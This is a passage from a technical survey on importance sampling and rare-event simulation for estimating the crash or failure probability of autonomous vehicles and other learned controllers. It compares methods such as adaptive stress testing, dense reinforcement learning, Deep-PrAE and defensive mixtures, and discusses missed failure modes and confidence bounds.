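The method uses the surrogate to identify critical moments, so the estimate can be wrong when the surrogate is a poor match for the tested car. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a 20-second simulation, in 0.1-second steps, of a car overtaking two others. When the surrogate drove more conservatively than the tested car, the estimate did not converge to the crash rate found by plain Monte Carlo. A cautious surrogate avoids crashes that the tested car would have, so the method treats the situations leading up to those crashes as harmless and seldom generates them.

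Yang and colleagues corrected the estimates for all three cars they tested by averaging three surrogates with different driving styles. With equal weights, this sped up testing by a factor of 27 to 36. Adjusting the weights to each car during testing raised the factor to between 43 and 46. For the one learned controller, the number of tests fell from 157 million to 5.7 million with equal weights and to 3.7 million with adjusted weights.

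These savings are much smaller than those on the motorway. The finer time steps are probably part of the reason, since a dangerous two-second braking manoeuvre now consists of twenty separate choices, each of which can add a factor to the weight.

The newest description of the method, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), makes coverage harder to judge. The paper proposes the method as part of an independent safety test for driverless cars. Its text still describes a weighted average of natural and critical manoeuvres, but the printed formula contains only the critical part, multiplied by 3,000. Under this formula, the probabilities would add up to 3,000, and any manoeuvre that the surrogate rates as harmless would never occur. This is presumably a misprint, but a regulator adopting the test would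 need the correct formula, because the proof of unbiasedness relies on the missing term.

### Training the adversary on critical states

A tester can also train a neural network to choose the adversary's manoeuvres. Ordinary reinforcement learning does badly at this because nearly all of its training data come from uneventful driving. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) explain the difficulty in terms of the gradient, the direction in which each round of training changes the network. Training estimates the gradient by averaging over many samples. If the uneventful samples contribute zero on average, they add only noise, and discarding them leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

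Under the further assumption that individual gradients are about as large in uneventful driving as in critical moments, discarding the uneventful samples reduces the variance at least in proportion to the share of samples that are critical. If that share is one in a million, the variance falls by a factor of a million or more. Liu and Feng think the assumption is most plausible early in training, when the network is still close to random. If the gradients from uneventful samples are near zero individually, and not just on average, there is much less noise to remove.

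The critical set needs near misses as well as crashes, so that the network can learn what separates the two. It should exclude the many moments in a crashed run that came before anything dangerous had happened.

This approach is called dense reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues use a version of it, with a table of values in place of a neural network, to learn how likely each manoeuvre is to cause a crash:

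1. Start each training run in a state that at least one surrogate marks as critical.
2. Simulate the run, and update the table only for critical states.
3. Cut the uneventful states out of the sequence and join the critical ones together, so that information about a crash passes straight back to the earlier decisions that led to it.

The table provably converges to the correct values if at least one surrogate marks each state that is critical for the tested car. Here too, the training leaves out any hazard that no surrogate recognises.

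Like any poor proposal that still covers the failure set, a badly trained adversary costs precision but does not bias the final estimate.

The Michigan researchers published the neural-network version in *Nature* in 2023. According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), they drove real cars on two test tracks, one urban and one motorway, among virtual vehicles that the network controlled. The university gives the saving as a factor of one thousand in its headline, "thousands of times" in the article, and also as 99.99% of the test miles, which would be a factor of 10,000.

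### A proposal that depends on the state

The methods above need a list of manoeuvres and a surrogate to rate them. The state-dependent method from Stanford needs neither. It learns a distribution q(u | s) over continuous disturbances, such as a gust of wind or an error in a sensor reading, as a function of the current state. A small neural network takes the state as input and returns the mean and spread of a normal distribution, from which the simulator draws the next disturbance. Before learning begins, the researchers train the network to reproduce the natural disturbances. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

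1. Simulate a batch of trajectories with the current network, and store each one with its weight.
2. Pair each new trajectory with one from a retained set, and replace the old one with a probability that depends on the ratio of their weights. A smooth penalty stands in for the hard line between failing and passing, so that near misses can enter the set.
3. Refit the network so that the disturbances in the retained set become more likely in the states where they occurred.
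4. Go back to step 1.

The final estimate uses every stored trajectory, including those from the learning rounds.

One test system is a pendulum that a controller has to keep upright against random pushes, and it can fall to either side. A proposal that ignores the state has to push the same way on average throughout. When fitted with the cross-entropy method, this proposal pushed only one way, and its estimates were 54% too low on average, with little variation between trials. The state-dependent proposal pushes the pendulum towards whichever side it already leans, so it finds falls to both sides. On the F-16, it increases the error in the measured roll angle just before the autopilot would pull up, which delays the manoeuvre.

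Every method had 50,000 trajectories, and each test was repeated ten times. The errors below are average absolute errors relative to the true probability.

| System | Steps | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy, ignoring the state | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 100 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 9% |
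| Aircraft avoiding another | 40 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 200 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The paper compares errors without reporting a speed-up, but one can be calculated from the formula for plain Monte Carlo error. To match the state-dependent errors, plain simulation would need about 180 times as many runs for the pendulum and 18 to 27 times as many for the other three. The pendulum figure is rough because its "true" probability was estimated from ten million plain runs with about 196 failures, which leaves it uncertain by 7%.

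The F-16 result is the most relevant to the problem of long products. The network alters six quantities at each of 200 steps, or 1,200 numbers in all, and the estimate is still good. This is possible because the network can leave the natural distribution almost unchanged in states where a disturbance makes no difference, which keeps the weight factor close to 1. However, the pendulum and the crosswalk car both follow fixed rules, and a learned controller may react less regularly to its state.

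### What an unbiased crash rate is unbiased about

In *TeraSim*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) build the Michigan methods into an open-source traffic simulator that other driving software can connect to. The simulator adds "adversities" to natural traffic, which are dangerous acts with a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a driver may fail to brake when the car ahead is within 20 metres and at least 5 metres per second slower. The simulator can make adversities more frequent during a test, and Sun and colleagues describe the resulting crash rates as unbiased.

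That description contains two separate claims. The first is that weighting corrects for the extra adversities, so the estimate is unbiased for the model risk P0(F), provided the proposal covers every failure. Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" in this sense when they describe their results relative to the naturalistic environment.

The other claim is that the simulated natural traffic matches real traffic, which would make the estimate unbiased for the real risk P(F) as well. No theorem about weights can establish this. Sun and colleagues use recorded driving data and adjust the adversities until simulated accident rates agree with crash statistics, so support for the claim depends on how closely those rates agree.

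One of the paper's examples shows how simulated traffic could fail to match real traffic. A car cuts in front of the tested vehicle, which brakes to a halt and then pulls away so hesitantly that the driver behind runs into it. How often this happens on real roads depends on how people react to a car that hesitates in a way human drivers rarely do. Data on people driving behind other human drivers contain little about that reaction, and a simulator could reproduce overall crash statistics perfectly while modeling it wrongly.

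Sun and colleagues tested the planning module of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes. They estimate 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 240 miles, about 2,000 times their figure for human drivers. They give no confidence interval, but even a large sampling error would not eliminate a gap that wide. The planner received the exact positions of all surrounding objects, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by faulty perception.

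The result is also a weak test of the rare-event method because, at one crash every 240 miles, plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in 24,000 miles. The speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times that Sun and colleagues mention comes from the group's earlier studies.

### Searching for crashes with a commercial lorry

Nearly all of these methods have been tested on simple or academic driving software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) worked with Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving lorries, to test its commercial planner in simulation. In the main scenario, another vehicle merges close to the lorry, and the simulator adds random error to the vehicle's perceived position at each time step. Under plain Monte Carlo sampling, a standard academic driver model crashed in 40% of runs, while the commercial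 planner had no crashes in 2,000 runs.

The researchers then tried two search methods. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses the position errors and is rewarded for causing a collision and for using likely errors. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a diffusion model on error sequences, repeatedly keeping the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together. Each method had 1,000 training runs before the evaluation.

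| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs with a crash | Average log-likelihood of the errors in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0 | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Both searches found failures, but neither estimated the probability of failure. Despite its title, the study contains no importance-weighted estimate. The 94.6% is the crash rate under an adversary trained to cause crashes. The 2,000 plain runs produced no crashes, so by the 3/N rule, the crash probability in this scenario is below 0.15% with 95% confidence, under the assumed sensor errors.

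The log-likelihoods show that the 94.6% has little to do with real use. A log-likelihood is a sum over time steps, so small differences at each step add up. The gap of about 1,380 between the two methods corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e¹³⁸⁰, a number with 600 digits. Even allowing for runs of different lengths, the crashes found by stress testing contribute almost nothing to P0(F). The crashes found by diffusion-based sampling are about as likely as ordinary Monte Carlo runs and more varied, so they are a better guide to what might happen on the road. The paper classifies five of these nine crashes as planner failures and four as ones the lorry could not have avoided by braking.

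Either search would need further work to produce an estimate. The stress-testing adversary draws its errors from a distribution with a known density, so a tester could compute weights, but they would be extremely unequal because the adversary had converged on a single pattern of failure. Diffusion-based sampling tries to draw from q*, but a tester cannot estimate p from those draws alone.

Any such estimate would also depend on an error model that nobody measured. Warner and colleagues chose a normal distribution whose spread grows with distance, and treat it as the worst that a sensor meeting the specification could do. They argue that a lorry with a better sensor should be at least as safe. That seems right for the size of the errors, but how long they persist also matters. The crashes happened only when the perceived position was shifted to the left over many time steps. A run of leftward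 errors that long is extraordinarily unlikely if errors are drawn independently at each step, but a slightly misaligned sensor would produce one every time, with errors well within the specified size.

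## Missed failure modes and statistical guarantees

A proposal distribution that can reach every failure in theory may still miss a large group of failures in any test of practical size. The estimate is then too low, even though its calculated error is small.

### A controller that fails on both sides

In the one-input example, adding failures below −5 to those above 5 left the estimate at half the true value. If the lower failures begin at −4.5 instead, their probability is 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, and the true failure probability is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ for the upper side alone.

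A tester could easily miss failures on the lower side. Suppose the safety score worsens gradually as x rises towards 5, while on the lower side the controller works perfectly down to −4.5 and then fails abruptly. The cross-entropy method and subset simulation would both follow the gradual decline up to 5 and miss the lower failures. The failure predictor of Uesato and colleagues would also miss them if weaker versions of the controller had never failed on that side.

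A sample of 570 draws from a normal proposal centred on 5 gives an estimate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, with a calculated relative error of 10%. The true value is nearly thirteen times higher. Repeating the whole test ten times would give similar estimates.

The estimator is still unbiased, but that doesn't help a tester in practice. The proposal produces an input below −4.5 about once in 10²¹ draws. Such an input has a weight of at least 1.6 × 10¹⁵, so a single one among 570 draws would raise the estimated probability to at least 2.8 trillion. The average over all possible tests is correct only because these extremely rare, huge estimates balance the usual ones, which are too low.

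| Proposal | Typical estimate from 1,000 draws | Draws needed for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal (plain Monte Carlo) | 0 | 27 million |
| Normal centred on 5, standard deviation 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10²³ |
| Normal centred on 0, standard deviation 5 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, give or take 20% | 3,900 |
| Equal mixture of normals centred on 5 and −4.5 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, give or take 10% | 940 |

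When the controller failed only above 5, the wide normal needed about ten times as many draws as the normal centred on 5. Now the wide normal is far better, but a tester comparing their calculated errors would still prefer the one centred on 5.

### Why the observed variance cannot reveal the miss

The true squared relative error of a single draw from the normal centred on 5 is about 4 × 10²¹, and nearly all of it comes from the lower side. The tester has to estimate this error from the sampled weights, which come only from the upper side. The estimate is therefore about 5.7, the value the error would have if the lower side did not exist.

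*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this. The controller fails above γ or below −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3, and the proposal is a normal distribution centred on γ. As γ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially. Yet if the number of runs grows only polynomially in γ, the estimate approaches the probability of failure above γ alone, and the calculated relative error stays modest.

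The exact condition for such an estimate to converge appears in Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. Let X be a draw from q*, the distribution of inputs among real failures. As failures get rarer and the number of draws N changes with them, the ratio of the estimate to p tends to 1 if and only if

w(X)/(Np) → 0 in probability.

In other words, a typical real failure must have a weight much smaller than Np. In the example, 92% of real failures lie below −4.5, so N would have to be far larger than 4 × 10²⁰. The condition applies to weights at draws from q*, but the tester calculates the variance from draws from q. If draws from q hardly ever land in a region, the calculation contains no information about the weights there.

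A tester can still use the condition to check the proposal against failures known from another source, such as a falsification search or a crash on the road. Computing the weight each failure would have had under the proposal takes no simulation. A weight far above Np is a sign that the proposal undersamples failures of that kind, although those failures may have negligible probability.

Some testers keep sampling until the calculated variance falls below a chosen tolerance. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that this criterion will very probably be met within a number of draws that depends only on the tolerance, however hard the problem is. Their bound on that number is around 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem is only an objection in principle. But they also found the criterion misleading with far fewer draws. They simulated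 100 tosses of a fair coin up to a million times and reweighted the results to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The calculated error stayed fairly small while the actual error was larger.

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose using the largest importance weight's share of the total as a diagnostic. They expect it to work in many natural problems, but they give a case where it fails. Suppose the sampler draws uniformly from a million numbers, one of which carries half the target probability while the rest share the other half equally. Until the sampler draws that one number, all the sampled weights are equal and the diagnostic looks excellent. A missed failure mode can mislead the diagnostic in the same way.

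### Bounded relative error

A test cannot show that it has covered every failure mode, so a guarantee has to come from a proof. One of the strongest standards is bounded relative error, which applies to a series of problems in which failure becomes ever rarer, for example because the failure threshold moves further out. An estimator meets this standard if the relative error of a single draw stays below a fixed constant as the failure probability p tends to zero. The number of draws needed for a given accuracy, such as 10%, then stays bounded as failures become rarer.

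Logarithmic efficiency is a weaker standard that allows the number of draws to grow, but more slowly than any power of 1/p. In the one-sided example, a normal distribution centred on the threshold meets only this standard, because the number of draws it needs grows slowly as the threshold moves out.

Bounded relative error doesn't limit how large the constant is, so an estimator could have it and still need a billion runs. It also describes an estimator's behavior across a series of problems, while a tester has one controller with one failure probability. The proof holds only under its assumptions about the failure set. Li and colleagues assume a smooth boundary and a single failing input that dominates all the others, and they acknowledge that the second assumption is hard to verify in high dimensions. If that assumption is false, a shifted proposal can have a higher variance than plain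 Monte Carlo, as in the two-sided example.

An estimate can be good even when its theoretical variance is enormous. If the lower failures began at −10 instead of −4.5, they would add only 8 × 10⁻²⁴ to p. By the variance formula, 10% error would still require more than 10¹⁹ draws, but 570 draws would almost always give an answer of about the right size.

### Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation

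Arief and colleagues designed Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE), a method that overestimates the risk when it has not explored some region. It relies on dominating points, the most likely failures in different parts of the failure set.

For independent standard normal inputs, each such point has a plane through it, perpendicular to the line from the origin to the point. The point is the most likely input beyond its plane. The list of dominating points is complete when every failure lies beyond the plane of at least one of them. In the two-sided example, the points are 5 and −4.5. A mixture of normals centred on all the dominating points is logarithmically efficient under mild conditions, but leaving one out can lead to the hidden underestimate described above.

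The method assumes that the failure set is orthogonally monotone. This means that if an input causes a failure, any input that is at least as extreme in every coordinate does too. The procedure has five steps:

1. Simulate a first batch of inputs, chosen by any rare-event method, and record which ones fail.
2. Clear the inputs that must be safe. If an input passes, monotonicity implies that every milder input passes too, so each passing run clears a whole box between itself and the origin.
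3. Train a neural network to separate failures from passes, then adjust its threshold until everything it classes as safe lies inside the cleared boxes. The remaining inputs form an outer approximation, which contains every failure along with some safe inputs.
4. Find the most likely input in the outer approximation and set aside everything beyond its plane. Repeat with what is left until nothing remains. The network's boundary consists of flat pieces, so an optimiser can search it systematically for these points.
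5. Draw inputs from a mixture centred on the points found, and compute the weighted share that falls inside the outer approximation.

Step 5 needs no further simulation, because the network determines whether a draw is inside the outer approximation. The estimate converges to the model probability of that set, which is at least P0(F). Arief and colleagues prove that the estimate has at most a chosen small probability of falling more than a chosen fraction below P0(F), and that the number of draws needed grows only polynomially in log(1/p). They call this a relaxed efficiency certificate because it limits underestimates but not overestimates.

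The two-sided example shows how leaving a region untested raises the bound. Suppose the most extreme passing runs are at 4.9 and −4.4. If the tester applies monotonicity separately on each side of zero, everything between them is safe, and the outer approximation has a probability of 5.9 × 10⁻⁶, or 1.6 times the true value. If no run had gone below −1, the bound would be about 16%, which is useless as an estimate but would show that the region below −1 needs more testing.

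### What Deep-PrAE assumes and how it performed

The input model must have a known density with light tails, meaning that extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. Step 4 also uses a transform of that density, which is easy to compute for normal inputs but unavailable for many others. Arief and colleagues suggest fitting a mixture of normals in such cases, but the certificate would then apply to the fitted mixture.

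Monotonicity is a stronger assumption, and a learned controller could easily violate it. A network might brake correctly when the car ahead stops hard but respond too late when it slows gently. The passing run with the hard stop would then mark a box of scenarios as safe even though some of them are failures, and the "upper bound" could be too low without any sign of it.

Arief and colleagues ran four experiments:

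- **Two inputs and two dominating points.** At one setting, the true probability was 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. With 30,000 samples, the upper bound and a matching lower bound always enclosed the true value. The cross-entropy method with a single normal proposal found one of the two points and came out about 50% too low, while usually reporting an error below 5%. Splitting came out 30% to 40% too low. Cross-entropy with a mixture of two normals worked well.
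- **Failure anywhere outside a five-dimensional ball.** Every point on the ball's surface is equally likely, so there are infinitely many dominating points. For a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, cross-entropy proposals with 25 to 75 components were too low, again with small reported errors. Deep-PrAE gave valid upper bounds, using 49 to 153 points depending on the size of the network.
- **A ten-step random walk.** The upper bounds were valid and at most 2.5 times the true value.
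- **A car following another car.** The input was 15 random changes in the leading driver's throttle. Plain Monte Carlo produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. The cross-entropy method with a single normal and splitting both gave lower estimates than two methods with more flexible proposals, which suggests that they missed some crashes.

The neural network in step 3 mainly improves efficiency. Using the cleared boxes directly would also give a valid bound, but their jagged boundary creates far too many dominating points. At one setting in the car-following test, the boxes had 5,644 dominating points, compared with 42 for the network.

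The car-following test is the closest to real use but provides the weakest evidence for the guarantee. The following car used the Intelligent Driver Model, a short set of hand-written equations, rather than a learned controller. The true crash probability was unknown. Arief and colleagues checked monotonicity by plotting five of the 15 inputs in pairs, and describe the problem as close to monotone.

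They also report that 1,000 runs, taking about 400 seconds, would be enough to assess whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸ with a relative error of about 1%, while plain Monte Carlo would take 3.7 months. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, gives a time of 1.1 hours for methods without a certificate. The 1% is the sampling error of the upper bound, which may itself be well above the crash rate.

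### What a defensive mixture costs

A defensive mixture needs no assumption about the shape of the failure set. If half the tests come from P0 and half from a chosen proposal, no importance weight exceeds 2.

When the controller fails only above 5, the mixture's draws from P0 are practically wasted, and the number of draws needed for a 10% error rises from 570 to about 1,240. When it also fails below −4.5, the mixture reduces the number needed from 4 × 10²³ to 50 million, but plain Monte Carlo would need only 27 million.

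The mixture also does little to reveal the missed failure mode in a small test. Of 1,240 draws, about 620 come from P0, and the chance that any of them falls below −4.5 is 0.2%. The tester would almost certainly still report 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ with an error of 10%. The first failure below −4.5 would take about 600,000 draws on average to appear, and it would raise the estimate more than tenfold.

### Finite-sample bounds

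Because a defensive mixture limits the weights, it allows a confidence bound that holds for any finite number of tests. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one from an empirical Bernstein inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded variables can stray from its mean, given their observed variance. With probability at least 1 − β,

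P0(F) ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where V is the observed variance of the weighted outcomes and W is the largest possible weight. This is the version that their proof supports; the printed theorem puts the last term under the square root by mistake.

The last term protects against failures that the test has missed, but it makes the bound require many runs when failures are rare. With W = 2 and 95% confidence, the term is about 17/N. After 1,240 draws in the two-sided example, the upper bound is 1.4%, which is valid but thousands of times too high. Certifying that a risk of about 10⁻⁶ is below 2 × 10⁻⁶ takes at least 17 million runs. With that many runs, plain Monte Carlo would produce about 17 failures, and the standard upper bound for counts would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

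A tighter inequality could improve on this only slightly. Suppose a failure region has model probability m, and the half of the tests not drawn from P0 never land in it. All N tests then miss the region with probability (1 − m/2)^N, which is 5% when m is about 6/N. A 95% upper bound that must hold for every possible failure set therefore cannot reliably be below about 6/N, twice the 3/N bound that plain Monte Carlo gives after N runs without a failure. Getting a guarantee from far fewer runs requires an assumption about where failures can occur, such as the monotonicity assumption in Deep-PrAE.

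Dietrich and colleagues tested their method on fairly common failures, for which the last term matters less. In a cruise-control simulation with a failure probability of 0.845%, their bound approached the true value faster than the standard bound for plain Monte Carlo did. For a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, a million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for plain Monte Carlo and a true value of about 1.37%. Only 15% of the quadrotor tests came from the learned proposal, because it did not capture all the failures.

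Stronger assumptions allow much smaller samples. Wang, Katsevich and Tong (2026), in *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events*, treat normally distributed inputs whose failures cluster around one most likely point. Their proposal follows the curved edge of the failure set near that point and places a share v of the draws beyond the curve and the rest in front of it. The squared relative error is

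(1/N) · [1/v − 1 + ε₁/v + ε₂/(1 − v)],

plus an exponentially small term. Here ε₁ and ε₂ measure how far the real edge and density depart from the approximations. If both approximations were perfect and v were 0.9, 11 draws would give a 10% error.

This result holds when all the draws land in a region around the most likely point, which they do with high probability. Wang and colleagues bound ε₁ and ε₂ in terms of the number of inputs, the rarity of failure and the shape of the edge, but their formulas omit some numerical constants. To compute these bounds, a tester would also need the second derivatives of the edge. A second failure region like the one in the two-sided example would violate the assumption of a single cluster.

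Most theory treats the proposal as fixed, although testers usually learn it from earlier runs. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann, 2026) separates the error in learning the proposal from the ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as one over the square root of the number of draws. It measures the learning error by the average gap between the learned density and its target, which can be q*. Adding a defensive component stabilizes the weights but moves the proposal further from that target, and the paper's bounds help testers choose the component's share of the proposal.

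If the earlier runs found only the upper failures, the total gap between the learned density and q* would be about 1.8 out of a maximum of 2, so the bound would correctly indicate a very large error. But the tester could not calculate that gap without already knowing about the lower failures.

All these guarantees take the input distribution P0 as given, so they apply to P0(F), not to the real failure probability P(F). Dietrich and colleagues chose a uniform distribution of starting conditions for the cruise control and a truncated normal for the quadrotor, and their confidence levels hold only for those distributions. In the two-sided example, passing runs at 4.9 and −4.4 gave a valid upper bound of 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ on P0(F). If the real inputs had a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, P(F) would be 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, four times the bound.

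## What the generative model of inputs must supply

Every method described so far estimates P0(F), the probability of failure under the input model. That number is close to the real risk only if the input model is accurate in the rare situations where the controller fails, and those are the situations with the least data. Developers usually judge a generative model by its typical output, which is a much easier test.

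### Support wherever real failures occur

Suppose real failures occur in a set M of inputs where the model has no support, meaning that it never produces them and P0(M) = 0. The estimate then leaves out all of P(M), the real probability of those inputs, however many simulations the tester runs. A better proposal distribution q doesn't help, because any crash it finds in M gets an importance weight p0(x)/q(x) of zero.

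The motorway simulation of O'Kelly and colleagues starts every car at between 10 and 20 metres per second (36 to 72 km/h), so no run can begin with a broken-down car in the lane. A model can also miss situations because it lacks the variables to describe them. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), a trade news report, describes cases that an engineer at the Chinese company Baidu presented as everyday hazards, including an arguing couple who suddenly lie down in the car's blind spot. A model that contains only vehicle positions and speeds cannot represent the couple.

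Sampling settings can also remove rare events from the model's support. An autoregressive model builds a scene one choice at a time, and developers often discard its least likely choices to keep the output plausible. If a driver cuts in with probability 1/1,000 at each step and the sampler discards the least likely 1% of choices, the generated scenes will contain no cut-ins, even though the network had learned how often they happen.

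A modeller can restore support by giving a small probability to the inputs missing from the data. That probability is a guess, and the estimated risk from those inputs is proportional to it.

### Correct probability there, and not only on average

Many generative models learn by maximising the average log-likelihood of real data, which is almost blind to rare events. Suppose abrupt cut-ins happen in one run in 100,000 on the road and one in a million in the model, which is otherwise perfect. The average log-likelihood then falls short of its best possible value by the relative entropy between the two distributions:

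10⁻⁵ · ln 10 + (1 − 10⁻⁵) · ln[(1 − 10⁻⁵)/(1 − 10⁻⁶)] ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

If every failure involves a cut-in, this tiny shortfall accompanies a tenfold underestimate of the risk. A test set of 10,000 real runs would not reveal it, since nine in ten such sets would contain no cut-in.

A weather model had the same problem. In *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators*, Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026) found that the tropical cyclones in their generated atmospheric states varied from one saved version of the network to the next. Averaging the weights over training improved the cyclone statistics without worsening the other climate statistics, so checking ordinary weather would not have shown which version to use.

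The generative model can be wrong about inputs that the controller handles safely, as long as it gives the right total probability to the inputs on which the controller fails. But the set of failing inputs changes with every new version of the controller, so a model used for many versions has to be accurate wherever any of them might fail.

### Correct dependence between inputs

A model can have the right distribution for every single input and still be badly wrong about the probability of combinations. In Subedi and colleagues' climate emulator, a July in the Pacific Northwest that was both extremely hot and extremely dry had a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the separate probabilities of extreme heat and extreme dryness would give 10⁻⁸, about 1,400 times too low.

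Crashes often happen only when several things go wrong at once, and in traffic these things often share a cause. Heavy rain reduces tyre grip, hides lane markings and blurs the camera image at the same time. A model that draws grip, visibility and image quality independently gives this combination far too low a probability. O'Kelly and colleagues drew the starting positions, headings and speeds of their cars from separate distributions, although drivers in dense traffic adjust their speed to the cars around them.

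### Road users who react to the controller

For years, engineers have tested new software by replaying recorded drives. In an example from Gasgoo, the updated car changes lanes a second earlier than it did in the recording. Real drivers would adjust, but the recorded cars keep to their old paths. The replay may therefore show a crash that any driver would have avoided by braking, and it will miss any crash caused by drivers reacting to the early lane change.

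The model has to supply these reactions through the factors P(u | s) in a trajectory's likelihood. The controller's behaviour partly determines the state s, so a new controller may produce states that no human driver ever produced. O'Kelly and colleagues note that the simplest form of imitation learning, which fits actions to recorded states, performs poorly in states missing from the data.

### A density, or random numbers the tester can bias

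Importance sampling, unlike plain Monte Carlo, needs either a density p0(x) that the tester can compute or access to the random numbers the model uses to generate each input. Model classes differ greatly in which of these they provide.

The oldest class consists of fitted parametric distributions, such as a normal distribution for wind speed. A Bayesian network extends these to many dependent variables by giving each one a probability table that depends on a few others, its parents. The likelihood of an input is the product of the table entries:

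p0(x) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) · p(x₂ | parents of x₂) · …

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory built aircraft encounter models this way, from American radar tracks, to test collision-avoidance systems. One network samples the initial situation, including altitude, airspeed and climb rate, and a second samples the changes from one second to the next. A "correlated" model samples both flights together when air traffic control is likely to coordinate the aircraft, while an "uncorrelated" model samples them separately when they fly without such coordination.

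The likelihood is exact, and an engineer can read and question the tables. But the tables grow quickly. Five variables with ten ranges each have 100,000 combinations, and many of these will have no observations even in a large set of radar data. Removing links between variables leaves fewer combinations without data, but it also discards dependence between those variables.

Deep generative models can learn more complicated dependence, usually by transforming normally distributed noise. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, cite exact likelihoods as a main advantage of normalizing flows over variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks. Training a variational autoencoder gives only a lower bound on the likelihood, and generative adversarial networks provide no likelihood at all.

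| Model class | Likelihood of an input | What the tester can bias |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric distribution or Bayesian network | Exact | The inputs |
| Autoregressive model | Exact, as a product over choices | Each choice |
| Normalizing flow | Exact | The inputs or the noise |
| Driver network that outputs a distribution of actions | Exact for each action, given the state | Each action, or the network's weights |
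| Variational autoencoder | Lower bound | The noise |
| Generative adversarial network | None | The noise |
| Diffusion model | Approximate for the finished input, exact for each denoising step | The noise at each step |
| Video world model | Depends on whether it is autoregressive or a diffusion model | The choices or the noise |

"Exact" in this table means that the formula gives the density of the model's own output, so a flow can have an exact likelihood and still model traffic poorly.

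### Steering the noise

A missing density is only a computational obstacle, and testers can get round it. Let the generator be a function G that turns noise z, with known density φ, into an input x = G(z). The tester draws z from a biased density q and computes

p̂ = (1/N) Σ 1_F(G(zᵢ)) · φ(zᵢ)/q(zᵢ).

The q cancels as before, and the mean of the estimate is

∫ 1_F(G(z)) φ(z) dz = P0(F).

The density of x is not needed. G does not have to be invertible, and it can map many values of z to the same input. The tester only has to include in z every random number that the tests bias, and leave the rest unchanged.

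The price is a much larger space to search. A diffusion model with 200 steps draws fresh noise at each step for every number it generates. For an input of 428 numbers, that makes about 86,000 random numbers in all, counting the starting noise. Biasing them carelessly would scatter the weights, as biasing irrelevant steps of a trajectory does. Subedi and colleagues limit this by taking each shift from the gradient of a reward for approaching the rare event. If the shift moves the mean of a step by s standard deviations, a vector with one entry per number, and the step draws standard normal noise ε, the weight gains the factor

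exp(−|s|²/2 − s·ε).

The sampler already knows s and ε, so the correction needs no further evaluation of the network.

An alternative is to compute an approximate density. A diffusion model has an equivalent deterministic process that carries a finished sample back to pure noise, and the density follows from how much that process expands or contracts space. Manshausen and colleagues computed this density twice for each generated sample, with and without steering towards a cyclone near Miami, and used the ratio of the two densities as an importance weight.

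Under the strictest definition of a cyclone, weighted sampling had a relative error of 34%, compared with 41% for plain sampling. Drawing about 1.5 times as many plain samples would have matched that, but each weighted sample took 33 times as much computing as a plain one. Weighted sampling would compare better in a test where running the controller takes far longer than generating the input, because only the generation needs the extra computing.

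Both routes give a probability under the generator's own distribution. Subedi and colleagues prove that their estimate converges to the probability under the real data distribution if the network has learned the exact score (the gradient of the log density at every noise level) and the number of denoising steps grows without limit. A trained network's score is approximate, and its errors carry into the estimate. In their experiments with a fixed number of steps, the error from using finitely many steps grew as the event became rarer. Steering the noise therefore makes the estimate computable but does not test whether the generator produces inputs as often as they occur in reality.

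### Does an ensemble of networks represent a population of drivers?

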